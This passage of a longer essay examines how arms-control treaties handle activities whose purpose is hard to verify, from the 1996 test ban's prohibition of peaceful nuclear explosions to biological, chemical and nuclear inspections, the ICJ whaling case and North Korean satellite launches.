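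Nobody ever used the 1990 procedures at a PNE, because the last Soviet explosion on Nordyke's list took place in 1988. Even if they had worked perfectly, they would have suited only a world in which weapons testing was legal. Once governments set out to ban weapons tests, even a 5-kiloton PNE would offer its sponsor something nobody could legally obtain any other way.

### China's case for an exception

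Negotiations on a comprehensive ban opened in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, the successor to the Eighteen-Nation Committee in Geneva. In March 1995 Australia proposed prohibiting "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", wording that most delegations came to support. The last four words covered peaceful nuclear explosions. Russia had early reservations about a complete ban on them, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group that followed the talks. China was the only state to campaign openly for an exception.

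*Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) is the fullest account of the campaign. Johnson reported on the talks for disarmament groups and had earlier campaigned for a test ban at Greenpeace, so her judgements about motives call for some caution, but the official records confirm the main positions she attributes to governments.

The Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Thirty-Third Plenary Meeting* (1996) contains a speech of 28 March 1996 in which China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a disarmament treaty should not obstruct peaceful technology. He noted that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Treaty of Tlatelolco had both allowed for peaceful nuclear explosions (PNEs). He said China could not give up a potentially useful technology for ever, because it had a large population and little energy or mineral wealth per head. He accepted that others might misuse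 PNEs but thought that a strict approval procedure and international on-site monitoring could prevent this.

A senior Chinese general had already conceded that the American and Soviet programmes had ended amid environmental worries and with little economic benefit, but he did not think this justified banning the technology. He had a point, since the proposed treaty would last indefinitely and two disappointing programmes did not rule out a future use. Still, the argument relied on a possible future benefit, and Sha named no project that required a nuclear explosion.

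Two other delegates opposed the idea at the same meeting. Austria's ambassador objected to the health and environmental effects, and added that it would inevitably be unclear whether an explosion was peaceful or military. The Czech delegate called PNEs useless and, above all, not credible.

China had tried to calm fears of proliferation by reserving peaceful nuclear explosions (PNEs) for the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. India then proposed to extend the right to any party that had already conducted one, which would have included India because of its 1974 test. Johnson thinks India wanted recognition as a nuclear power and, since it did not expect to get it, also hoped to embarrass China. The amendment did put China in an awkward position. Giving the right to states with a record of "peaceful" explosions would have rewarded the ambiguity that other governments wanted to remove. Pakistan,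 otherwise close to China, opposed any provision for PNEs.

### The Russian and Iranian proposals

In February 1996 Russia gave China unexpected help by informally circulating an idea from its 1977–1980 test-ban talks with the United States and Britain. Under this idea, the treaty would suspend peaceful nuclear explosions until someone found a way to conduct them with no military benefit.

Iran proposed a different arrangement, based on an explosion's purpose, in the draft treaty it presented on 22 February. In exceptional circumstances, a state could ask the conference of all the treaty's parties to approve a particular explosion. The state would have to demonstrate a real scientific or civilian benefit, win the support of four-fifths of the parties and accept verification that the explosion was purely peaceful.

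Several governments that had opposed PNEs were interested because they expected that no request would ever meet these conditions, so China would get its clause without any explosions taking place. Some were willing to accept almost any workable compromise that kept China in the negotiations.

Disarmament groups objected that a state could not demonstrate the benefits of an explosion without first studying it, so a right to apply implied a right to do the research. If that right belonged to every party, it would conflict with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states had given up nuclear explosives of any kind. If it belonged only to the nuclear powers and states outside that treaty, the test ban would protect their research indefinitely. When asked which they intended, Iranian diplomats replied that the test ban should be non-discriminatory and should also conform to the Non-Proliferation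 Treaty, but they did not explain how both were possible.

A condition of "no military benefit" made this worse. To satisfy it, a government would need a device from which weapons designers could learn nothing, and weapons designers were the people best qualified to develop one. Even if no PNE ever took place, their laboratories could recruit staff, run calculations and study new devices for years on the grounds that they were trying to meet the treaty's requirement. The campaigners warned that the proposal could become "a life-saver for the nuclear weapon laboratories".

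It is also hard to see how anyone could have judged whether a proposal met the condition. To work out which results were new, inspectors would have needed detailed knowledge of the device and of the sponsor's existing warheads, and sharing that knowledge with an international inspectorate would itself have spread weapons expertise. Using an old, thoroughly tested design would not have solved the problem, because a successful explosion would have confirmed that the design still worked after years in storage, an assurance the nuclear powers would otherwise lose under a test ban. The American government later reached the same conclusion in its analysis of the finished treaty, which appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article VIII*. The government knew of no way to prevent PNEs from yielding military benefits and did not foresee one.

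Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan and Mexico led a growing group of states that opposed the Russian and Iranian ideas. Mexico's deputy foreign minister, Sergio González Gálvez, who had at first been interested, suggested another way to reassure China. The treaty could prohibit PNEs outright, and the parties could amend it if circumstances changed.

### How the compromise emerged

China next tried to reach a deal with the other nuclear powers. It would accept Australia's wording for Article I if a new Article II allowed the treaty's parties to permit PNEs by consensus. The chairman of the negotiations, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, left any such provision out of the draft treaty he presented on 28 May 1996.

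On 6 June, Sha announced that China could accept a temporary ban on PNEs, provided a future conference would reconsider it. Two days later, China tested a nuclear weapon. It said it would conduct one more test before September and then stop.

Other governments welcomed the concession on PNEs but pressed for more. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Thirty-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1996), Canada's ambassador, Mark Moher, warned on 13 June that even mentioning PNEs in the treaty would give the concept new recognition and might encourage research on it. He suggested that China record its view in a formal statement instead. Japan's ambassador described opposition to PNEs as "almost consensus" and urged China to accept the chairman's text without conditions.

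On 18 June China proposed that each review conference should consider PNEs as a matter of course. Canada, despite its objections, then worked with China on a version that other states could accept. They moved the clause from Article II, where it would have been next to the basic prohibition, to Article VIII, which covers treaty reviews. Ramaker included it in his revised draft of 28 June.

Under Article VIII, a review conference considers peaceful nuclear explosions only if a party requests it. If the conference decides by consensus that they may be permitted, it begins work on an amendment that must "preclude any military benefits". The parties must then approve the amendment at a separate conference, where a single objection can defeat it. A party that opposes these explosions can therefore block them at either stage, and they remain fully prohibited until both stages are complete.

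The "no military benefit" condition survived in Article VIII, but the article only makes it possible to change the ban. Iran's draft would have created a standing procedure for approving explosions, and a laboratory programme would have been the natural way to prepare an application. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Issue No. 6* (1996), which carried Johnson's report from Geneva that month, called the clause a face-saver and argued that no laboratory could use it to justify research. A determined laboratory might still try, but it would struggle to justify spending money on something that any one state could veto.

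### Weighing the explanations

The similarity between peaceful and military devices is the strongest explanation for the ban on peaceful nuclear explosions (PNEs), but it cannot be the only one. Governments had discussed that similarity at length in 1966 and still allowed for PNEs in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1976 agreement. By 1996 a loophole had become far more valuable, because the test ban would leave no legal way to test a weapon. The proposed ban also had no yield limit to restrict what a country could gain from a disguised test.

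Peaceful nuclear explosions had so few defenders by the 1990s because they were uneconomic. Moscow might have supported China more openly if the Russian gas industry had still depended on nuclear explosions to create storage cavities. This is a guess, but Russia's early reservations make it plausible. Poor economics alone would not have required a prohibition, since governments can leave unprofitable technologies unused.

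Contamination mattered to some delegations, including Austria's, and probably to the public. But a rule designed to protect health could have allowed deep explosions that kept nearly all their radioactivity underground. The treaty's preamble only mentions views that the ban "could contribute to the protection of the environment". France had resisted anything stronger, reportedly because it feared lawsuits against the nuclear powers over past tests.

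Diplomatic pressure explains when China retreated and why the compromise took such an odd form. China was almost alone, the conference had set a deadline of 28 June, and campaigners kept publicising deals that the nuclear powers were discussing in private. China also had more important aims. In August it won a rule that inspections need the approval of at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) describes this as a make-or-break issue for China.

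It is still unclear whether China ever wanted PNEs for their own sake. For two years most delegations assumed it was keeping the demand as a bargaining chip, but they began to doubt this as China put increasing effort into the issue. Johnson suggests that by June, whatever its original purpose, China had staked too much prestige on the demand to drop it without some concession. The other negotiators did not have to determine China's motive, because the clause they agreed on was safe either way.

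### Why the ban did not have to settle intent

Article I of the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 2019) prohibits any nuclear explosion, so inspectors have to establish only the physical facts of whether one took place and where.

The negotiators designed a monitoring system to determine whether a nuclear explosion had taken place. Seismic stations measure vibrations in the ground, underwater microphones pick up explosions at sea, other sensors pick up low-frequency sound in the air, and filters and gas detectors detect radioactive material. A seismic signal may not show whether an explosion was nuclear. Radioactive noble gases can help settle this, because they sometimes leak from an underground test that releases nothing else. Twenty stations detected North Korea's small test in 2006, when the network was only about 60% complete.

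None of this evidence would show what North Korea planned to do with a bomb, and the treaty does not require anyone to know. Under the 1976 agreement, by contrast, even a perfect measurement of yield could not show whether the explosion was also a weapons development test.

Article I also ruled out the arrangement in the Non-Proliferation Treaty under which a nuclear power could carry out explosions for other states. Its second paragraph, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Testing* (2026), forbids a state to cause, encourage or take part in a nuclear explosion anywhere. It would also prohibit another explosion like the one that sealed the gas well at Urtabulak.

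### What still counts as an explosion

Banning all nuclear explosions removed the dispute over their purpose but left one over how small an explosion the ban covers. The treaty does not define "nuclear explosion". At first, the United States, Britain, France and Russia hoped to keep the right to conduct very small explosions. China feared that it lacked the technology for such tests, and proposed to prohibit any weapons test explosion that released nuclear energy.

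In August 1995 the United States and France committed to a "zero-yield" ban, which would cover even the smallest nuclear explosion. Britain followed in September. Russia was angry about the decision and did not formally accept it until 14 May 1996. By then China had withdrawn its own proposed wording, because most delegations understood the Australian wording to contain no lower threshold. The treaty does not express the zero-yield standard as a number, so the standard rests on what governments said during the talks.

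The five nuclear powers interpret the standard as still permitting subcritical tests, in which chemical explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The US Department of Energy announced a series of these tests in November 1995, in the middle of the negotiations. Egypt, Pakistan and Sri Lanka criticised the plan, and many non-nuclear states suspected that the nuclear powers would keep improving their weapons by other means. Nigeria's ambassador called the draft a "nuclear weapon explosion limitation treaty".

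Egypt wanted to delete the word "explosion" from the first part of the prohibition so that the ban would cover all nuclear weapons tests. India proposed to ban any release of nuclear energy caused by rapidly compressing fissile or fusion material. That wording would probably have banned some laboratory fusion experiments in which lasers compress hydrogen fuel. The results of such experiments can interest both energy researchers and weapons designers. The five nuclear powers rejected such changes. Austria, which had no nuclear weapons to protect, was also willing to leave some experiments and simulations outside the ban because nobody could reasonably verify a rule against them.

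The disagreement over subcritical tests and computer simulations is mainly about what the treaty should have prohibited, whereas very small explosions are hard to detect and identify. An explosion inside a strong container that releases only as much energy as a few kilograms of ordinary explosive may produce no signal that a distant station can recognise. In May 2019 Robert Ashley, then director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia was probably not observing the zero-yield standard. Russia denied this. Even if outsiders learned of an experiment, it would be difficult to determine without access to the site whether a chain reaction had briefly sustained itself.

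### The treaty's legal status

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force. India blocked its adoption at the Conference on Disarmament in August 1996, so Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against, and the treaty opened for signature two weeks later.

According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states named in an annex have ratified it. One of them, India, announced before the text was final that it would not sign. According to Johnson's book, nine of the 44 had not ratified by the end of 2008, and three of those nine had not signed. Indonesia ratified in 2012, but Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, which brought the number of missing ratifications back to nine. Of the other eight states, China, Egypt, Iran,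 Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

The ban still has some legal effect. Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless the state makes clear that it no longer intends to join. The Non-Proliferation Treaty separately rules out PNEs for most states. The 1976 agreement between Washington and Moscow renews automatically every five years unless one of them gives notice, so its 150-kiloton limit did not lapse when they signed the broader ban.

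No state can yet use Article VIII, the review clause that China fought for, to ask for a peaceful nuclear explosion. The first review conference is due ten years after the treaty enters into force, which has not yet happened.

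## How have inspectors judged purpose when an activity stayed legal?

The test ban prohibited all nuclear explosions, whatever their purpose. Governments could accept this because hardly anyone still wanted nuclear explosions for civilian work. They could not ban vaccines, pesticides or nuclear power, so the treaties on biological weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear material left the underlying technology legal and tried to separate permitted uses from forbidden ones. A whaling treaty with an exception for research raised the same difficulty, and an international court eventually had to decide how to tell whether an activity serves its stated purpose.

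### Biological weapons: a purpose test without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Under Article I, a state may not develop, produce, acquire or keep microbes or toxins of a kind, or in an amount, that it cannot justify by a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting against a biological attack. The article also bans weapons and delivery equipment designed to use these agents for hostile purposes.

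Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention does not list forbidden organisms, so it covers new pathogens as well as known ones such as anthrax, but the lack of a list also makes the rule hard to apply. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002) point out in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* that the convention sets no limits on the type or quantity of agents in permitted work. Even releasing a pathogen in the open air can be lawful if it serves a protective purpose. They conclude that compliance in biodefence "depends largely on the judgement of intent", and that a government's view of its enemies inevitably affects this judgement.

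The Biological Weapons Convention provides no inspectors to judge purpose. Parties can consult one another or complain to the UN Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto. They have also agreed to exchange yearly declarations about their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories, but the declarations are not legally binding and responses have generally been poor.

### The Soviet institutes

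The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official text, committed the largest known violation. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that carried out research, development and production for biological weapons. Western governments became suspicious in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military facility at Sverdlovsk. They did not confront the Soviet leadership with detailed evidence until Vladimir Pasechnik, a research director at Biopreparat, defected to Britain in late 1989.

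In January 1991 an American and British team visited four Biopreparat institutes. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the site visits, writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that the long negotiations over terms had given the Soviet side time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, the hosts cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the aerosol test chambers. At Koltsovo, technical staff said they were working on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, officials said that explosive test chambers were for agricultural projects and that enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt.

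A visitor might have accepted any one of these explanations, but would have found it much harder to believe all of them at an institute that was also producing plague bacteria.

Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the past violation in 1992. That September, Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to open its non-military biological sites to visits. Teams visited four sites in October 1993 and January 1994. At three, they found signs of weapons work since 1975, such as large-scale production in hardened buildings, more containment than the current work required, and space for weapons-filling lines. Kelly thinks the visits confirmed Western intelligence assessments but did not produce a "smoking gun". Russia never opened its military laboratories, so the teams could not establish whether the programme had ended. The process lapsed in 1996, when the United States left a letter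 from the Russian foreign minister unanswered.

The inspectors owed much of their success to defectors. Pasechnik knew the first four institutes well and had given recent, detailed information about them. A second defector, Biopreparat's former deputy director Kanatjan Alibekov, had taken part in the early visits on the Soviet side and later confirmed that the Soviets had deceived the inspectors. Without this help, the inspectors would have seen only several microbiology institutes with some odd equipment and unhelpful managers.

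Moscow insisted on visits in return. In December 1991 its team saw derelict bunkers and filling lines left over from the American weapons programme, which had ended in 1969, and claimed that the United States was keeping a capability in reserve. Kelly dismisses this claim as an attempt to match Western accusations. Evans Medical, a vaccine company in Liverpool, gave Russian visitors the access they wanted and, in Kelly's view, showed that it had never done prohibited work. A cooperative host can therefore provide good evidence of innocence, at least for a single commercial site.

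American companies disliked this openness. Pfizer admitted the Russians to two of its sites only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thinks the industry's angry reaction contributed to the US government's later rejection of international inspections.

### American biodefence as a disputed purpose

In September 2001 journalists at the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects:

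- **Clear Vision.** From 1997 the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet designed to spray biological agents.
- **Bacchus.** Experts from a Pentagon agency used commercially available equipment to build a germ-production plant in the Nevada desert. They ran it with harmless substitutes for anthrax.
- **Jefferson.** The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to engineer a more potent strain of anthrax, similar to one that Soviet scientists had made, to find out whether the American vaccine would still work.

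US officials maintained that all three projects were defensive and therefore legal. They noted that the bomblet had no fuse, and CIA lawyers noted that nobody intended to produce a real agent at the Nevada plant. But Zanders and colleagues list creating more dangerous strains, developing delivery systems and building production plants among the activities that specialists widely regard as possible signs of an offensive programme. The American projects included each of these activities. An inspector who found the same combination in a hostile country would have had good reason for alarm.

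A government that might face a Soviet-designed bomblet has an obvious interest in measuring how far such a weapon spreads its contents, so these projects do not show that the United States wanted biological weapons. However, an attacker would want the same measurements, and the United States had left the projects out of its otherwise detailed yearly declarations. Zanders and colleagues attribute the international concern mainly to this secrecy. American officials replied that disclosure would reveal to enemies where the country's defences were weak. That is a plausible reason for secrecy, but any violator could give it too.

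Project Bacchus also directly tested whether military and civilian purposes can be told apart. Its organisers hoped that buying the parts for a germ plant would leave a recognisable pattern of purchases, but they found none. This suggests that sales records alone would be weak evidence of a weapons programme, though it was a single project with a budget of $1.6 million, and other plants might be easier to spot.

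### The verification protocol and its collapse

From 1995 to 2001 the convention's parties negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The chairman's draft of March 2001 would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, their most secure laboratories and certain production facilities. A new organisation could have made up to 120 randomly selected visits a year, no more than seven of them to any one country, and could also have investigated suspected violations.

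The drafters made little use of quantity limits, because someone with a tiny sample of bacteria can quickly grow a large stock. They focused on establishing what each state could do, and this approach would have left the state's purpose open to interpretation.

The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001, about six weeks before the newspaper revelations. It argued that a weapons facility could be small, temporary and indistinguishable from an ordinary laboratory, so inspectors would be unlikely to find one. It also argued that complete declarations of biodefence work would expose national secrets, but that letting states leave things out would allow a violator to hide its weapons work.

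The first argument is strong against the idea that visits could prove compliance, but weaker against the more modest aim of making violations riskier. A network like Biopreparat, with its large institutes, would have been harder to run with foreign visitors arriving at random. The European Union and Australia disagreed with the American view that the protocol's drawbacks outweighed its benefits. The United States also had secret projects, and Zanders and colleagues count its unwillingness to open them to scrutiny as another reason it rejected the protocol.

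That December, less than two hours before a review conference was due to close, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiators' mandate. The conference broke up without a final declaration.

The parties put verification back on the agenda only in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, at least provisionally, on about 93.5% of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But the group works by consensus, so any state can block the whole report. Delegates still disagreed over whether verification arrangements could be legally binding, a point the United States had raised. Even if they adopt the report, it would send verification to another working group for discussion rather than create an inspectorate.

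The group's final session opened on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted in a message to the session that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The next review conference is due in 2027.

### Chemical weapons: purpose, type and quantity

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, in force since 1997, begins with a similar purpose test. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons. In 2021, however, the parties ruled out using aerosols of certain incapacitating chemicals for law enforcement.

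The condition about type and quantity gives inspectors something to measure. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in some inks and can be turned into mustard gas in a single chemical step. If a pen manufacturer buys 20 tonnes a year but makes only enough ink to use five, inspectors can see that 15 tonnes are unaccounted for without knowing what the company's directors are planning.

The negotiators sorted the chemicals of greatest concern into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them.

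| | Example | Civilian use | Main limits and checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Almost none | Research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective work only, with no more than one tonne of all such chemicals per country |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Inks and dyes | Declaration above 1 tonne a year, inspection above 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year, inspection above 200 tonnes |

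Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compare the amounts an industrial plant has declared with its records and equipment, and look for signs that someone has made a Schedule 1 chemical or diverted material. They also visit some large plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals, because the owners might be able to convert these plants to make chemical weapons.

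The system has been most successful with weapons that governments admitted having. Zanders and colleagues report that by the end of 2001 the OPCW had carried out 1,117 inspections and overseen the destruction of 6,374 of the 69,869 tonnes of chemical agent that states had declared. States had destroyed the last declared stockpiles by 2023. Checks on civilian industry suffered more from a shortage of money. In 2001 inspectors completed 70% of their planned visits to Schedule 2 sites but only 29% of those to Schedule 3 sites.

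Routine inspections are also less useful against chemicals that are not on the lists. Robinson (2002) warned of "opportunistic chemical weapons", which a desperate state might obtain quickly by adapting its ordinary chemical industry, and which might look nothing like the listed chemicals. Events in Syria later showed how little industry a state might need. Chlorine is not listed, because cities worldwide use it to purify water. In 2016 investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for two gas attacks by helicopter, at least one of them probably with chlorine.

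The purpose test covered this use of chlorine because dropping it on a town serves no permitted purpose. But the investigators could establish the purpose only after the attacks.

The convention allows any party to demand a challenge inspection, at short notice, of a suspicious site that a state has not declared. No state requested one in the convention's first 25 years. A government that requested one would risk exposing its intelligence sources, and it would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing.

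### Nuclear safeguards: accounting for material

States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty may build reactors and enrich uranium for peaceful purposes. Under the standard agreement between these states and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), inspectors aim to detect in good time the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material, whether to make nuclear explosives or "for purposes unknown". If plutonium is missing and the state cannot account for it, inspectors can raise the alarm without proving that it went into a bomb.

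A significant quantity is roughly the amount with which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive device, allowing for losses during manufacture:

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20% or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |

Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction most easily, and enrichment raises its share. To look for missing material, inspectors use a simple balance:

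unaccounted material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a store begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg, it should end with 110 kg. If inspectors find only 101 kg, the missing 9 kg is more than a significant quantity.

Measurement errors matter most at large plants. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore also uses seals, cameras and more frequent checks.

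Inspectors can use accounting to check that nuclear material is where a state says it is, but not to determine why the state wants it. In 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60%, far above the level that ordinary power reactors use. Inspectors could weigh this material accurately, but governments still disagreed about its purpose.

### The inquiry into Iran's past weapons work

A few years earlier, the IAEA had tried to judge purpose more directly. It had collected evidence, much of it from member states, that Iranian organisations with military links had once worked on a nuclear warhead. Its *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) presents what it could establish.

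The agency's clearest conclusions were about nuclear material. It found no credible indications that Iran had diverted any in connection with possible military work. In 2011 inspectors had noticed a possible discrepancy of several kilograms of natural uranium in the records of old laboratory experiments. On review, the agency decided that this was within the normal uncertainty of accounting and measurement. The amount was also tiny compared with the 10 tonnes that count as a significant quantity of natural uranium.

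Dual-use equipment was harder to interpret. Iran had developed detonators that could fire within less than a microsecond of each other, which an implosion bomb needs to compress its core evenly. Iran said that it had wanted safer detonators after a series of accidents with explosives, and that its oil industry later needed them too. The five accidents it first listed did not fit the dates and had nothing to do with the detonator programme. A second list, of six accidents, fitted the dates better, although at least one apparently did not involve a detonator. These poor explanations made Iran's account less believable, but the IAEA acknowledged that civilian and conventional military use of such detonators was growing, and could conclude only that they had features relevant to a nuclear weapon.

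At Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, satellite images suggested that Iran had installed a large cylinder in 2000, possibly a chamber for testing explosives. The agency asked for access in February 2012, but its director general did not enter the building until September 2015. By then the cylinder was gone, and Iran had renovated the building, demolished five nearby structures and scraped away soil over a wide area. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but environmental samples contained no explosive compounds to support this. The agency could therefore reject Iran's explanation but could not confirm its own suspicion. It said the alterations had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify what had happened.

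Computer modelling provided stronger evidence, because some configurations in the reported studies made sense only for a nuclear explosive. Iran denied doing any such work, but the agency concluded that it had modelled a nuclear device before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. The calculations were incomplete.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) judged that Iran had made a coordinated effort to study matters relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some activities continued later. It found that the work had not advanced beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring certain skills, and it found no credible indications of such work after 2009. World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* (2015) reported that the agency's board adopted a resolution on the findings.

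These findings cover what Iran did and how it organised the work. The agency did not determine whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a bomb or only wanted the ability to build one. Iran's July 2015 nuclear deal with six powers avoided part of this problem for the future by directly restricting some kinds of weapons-related research.

### Scientific whaling: does the conduct fit the stated aim?

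The 1946 whaling convention allows a government to license its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". This exception mattered much more after the International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. Japan accepted the moratorium from the end of the 1986–87 season and began a research programme in the Antarctic the following season. It killed more than 6,700 minke whales over the next 18 years, then started a larger programme called JARPA II in 2005.

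Australia took Japan to court in 2010, arguing that the research was a disguise for commercial whaling. It quoted a Japanese official who had said in 1983 that the government's goal was "to ensure that our whaling can continue in some form or another". Japan replied that Australia had taken such statements out of context. Japan said it had started the research because supporters of the moratorium had argued there was too little data to manage whaling properly.

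In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice assessed Japan's whaling programme without trying to decide what Japanese officials really wanted. It first considered whether the programme involved scientific research at all, then whether its design and conduct were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. The court reasoned that governments often pursue several goals at once, so an official's other motives did not disqualify a programme. But the stated research aims had to be enough on their own to justify the number of whales killed. The court also held that whether the killing was for scientific research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception", and it expected Japan to explain the objective basis for its permits.

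The convention allows the meat to be sold, so selling it was not decisive either. But Japan could not fund the research by killing more whales than the research reasonably required.

This approach relied on a difference between commercial and scientific whaling. Japan itself told the court that commercial whalers choose valuable species and mostly catch large animals, while researchers may take species with little commercial value and select individuals at random. The judges could therefore compare JARPA II's plan with its results.

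| Species | Target per season | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke | 850, plus or minus 10% | 853 in the first season, about 450 in several later ones, 103 in 2012–13 |
| Fin | 50 | 18 in total over the first seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50 | None |

JARPA II's target for minke whales was about twice that of the earlier programme, although the two had similar aims. Japan had also launched JARPA II before the Whaling Commission's scientists had finished reviewing its predecessor. The court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales by relying more on non-lethal methods, such as taking small skin samples. By Japan's own calculations, the planned samples of fin and humpback whales were too small to provide the information it wanted.

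Japan's explanation of the low catches weakened its case further. It said much smaller catches could still produce meaningful results, yet it kept the same targets. The judges reasoned that, if so, the targets were larger than the research required. Japan had also killed about 3,600 minke whales but could point to only two peer-reviewed papers. Neither addressed the programme's objectives, and both relied on whales caught during its initial feasibility study.

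The court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them, though it accepted that JARPA II could broadly be described as research. It did not need to find a commercial motive, because it interpreted the whaling bans as covering all whaling that was neither for research nor for the subsistence of aboriginal communities. The bans therefore applied once Japan had failed to justify its use of the research exception.

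A government that planned its pretext more carefully might pass this test. Japan returned to the Antarctic in late 2015 with a new research programme and an annual target of 333 minke whales, then left the convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Still, the new target was well under half the old one. A state may have to scale down an activity to make a false purpose look reasonable, which is useful even if its intent never changes.

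### What each method requires inspectors to see

The judges in the whaling case and the visitors to Biopreparat both inferred purpose from conduct. Nuclear inspectors use the amount of missing material as a proxy for purpose, although the IAEA had to go back to examining conduct when it investigated Iran's past nuclear activities. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention combine the two approaches by checking whether the quantities of a chemical fit its declared use.

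| Method | Access it needs | Where it struggles |
|---|---|---|
| Biological purpose test | Laboratories, staff and research plans, with defectors or intelligence to show where to look | Military sites, and defensive work that resembles weapons development |
| Chemical declarations and inspections | Plant records, stocks, equipment and samples | Unlisted chemicals and undeclared sites |
| Nuclear material accounting | Records and measurements of all nuclear material, plus seals and cameras | Weapons research that uses no nuclear material |
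| Whaling judgment | Research plans, catch figures, publications and expert witnesses | A well-designed pretext |

A proxy for intent works only if a weapons programme needs what inspectors measure. Plutonium meets this condition well because a bomb needs kilograms of it. Quantity is less useful for judging work with bacteria, because a hidden sample can grow. In the 1990s the US Army made small batches of dried anthrax to test detectors and decontamination methods, reportedly with about a trillion spores per gram and rarely more than ten grams at a time. A limit low enough to exclude a dangerous quantity could also have prohibited this defensive work.

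The whaling test seems better suited to biology, because a panel could compare a laboratory's experiments with its stated defensive aim. A panel reviewing Project Jefferson would have asked why testing the vaccine required a new strain, how much of the strain the scientists planned to make and what they would do with the results. The answers might have been convincing, but they would also have shown where the vaccine failed, which is the kind of information the United States wanted to keep secret when it refused to open its biodefence work to inspection.

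## Where else have states banned an activity because they could not check its purpose?

The judges in the whaling case could compare Japan's programme with its stated aims because the programme was large, legal and well documented. Governments facing a hostile state, or work that leaves few records, have sometimes banned the activity itself without making that comparison, as they did with peaceful nuclear explosions (PNEs) in 1996. They have done the same with rockets, weapons-related research, aircraft and incapacitating gases, though doubt about purpose was seldom their only reason.

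### Satellite launches and missiles

In 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that North Korea launch no more ballistic missiles. In April 2009 North Korea launched a long-range rocket and said it was carrying a satellite. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in May, and the Security Council responded with Resolution 1874, which prohibited "any launch using ballistic missile technology", whether or not the rocket carried a satellite.

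A rocket has to reach nearly 8 kilometres per second to put a satellite into low orbit, and an intercontinental missile needs only slightly less. Both need powerful engines, accurate guidance and stages that separate cleanly. The main difference is that a warhead must survive the heat of re-entering the atmosphere.

Foreign radar operators can usually tell from a rocket's path whether it was heading for orbit, so they can often check the immediate purpose of a launch, but not how much missile designers learned from it. Even a genuine satellite launch might help a missile programme, just as a nuclear explosion meant only to dig a canal might have helped a weapons laboratory. The benefit may have been smaller than the Security Council feared, since the intercontinental missiles that North Korea tested in 2017 used different engines from its satellite launchers.

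The rule was easy to apply but did not stop the launches. North Korea launched another satellite on 7 February 2016, a month after a nuclear test. The UN Security Council responded with its fifth resolution on the country in ten years (Philipp, 2016, *States Adopt New North Korea Sanctions*). In 2017 the Council recorded repeated further violations, including what North Korea itself called tests of intercontinental missiles. North Korea put a reconnaissance satellite into orbit in November 2023.

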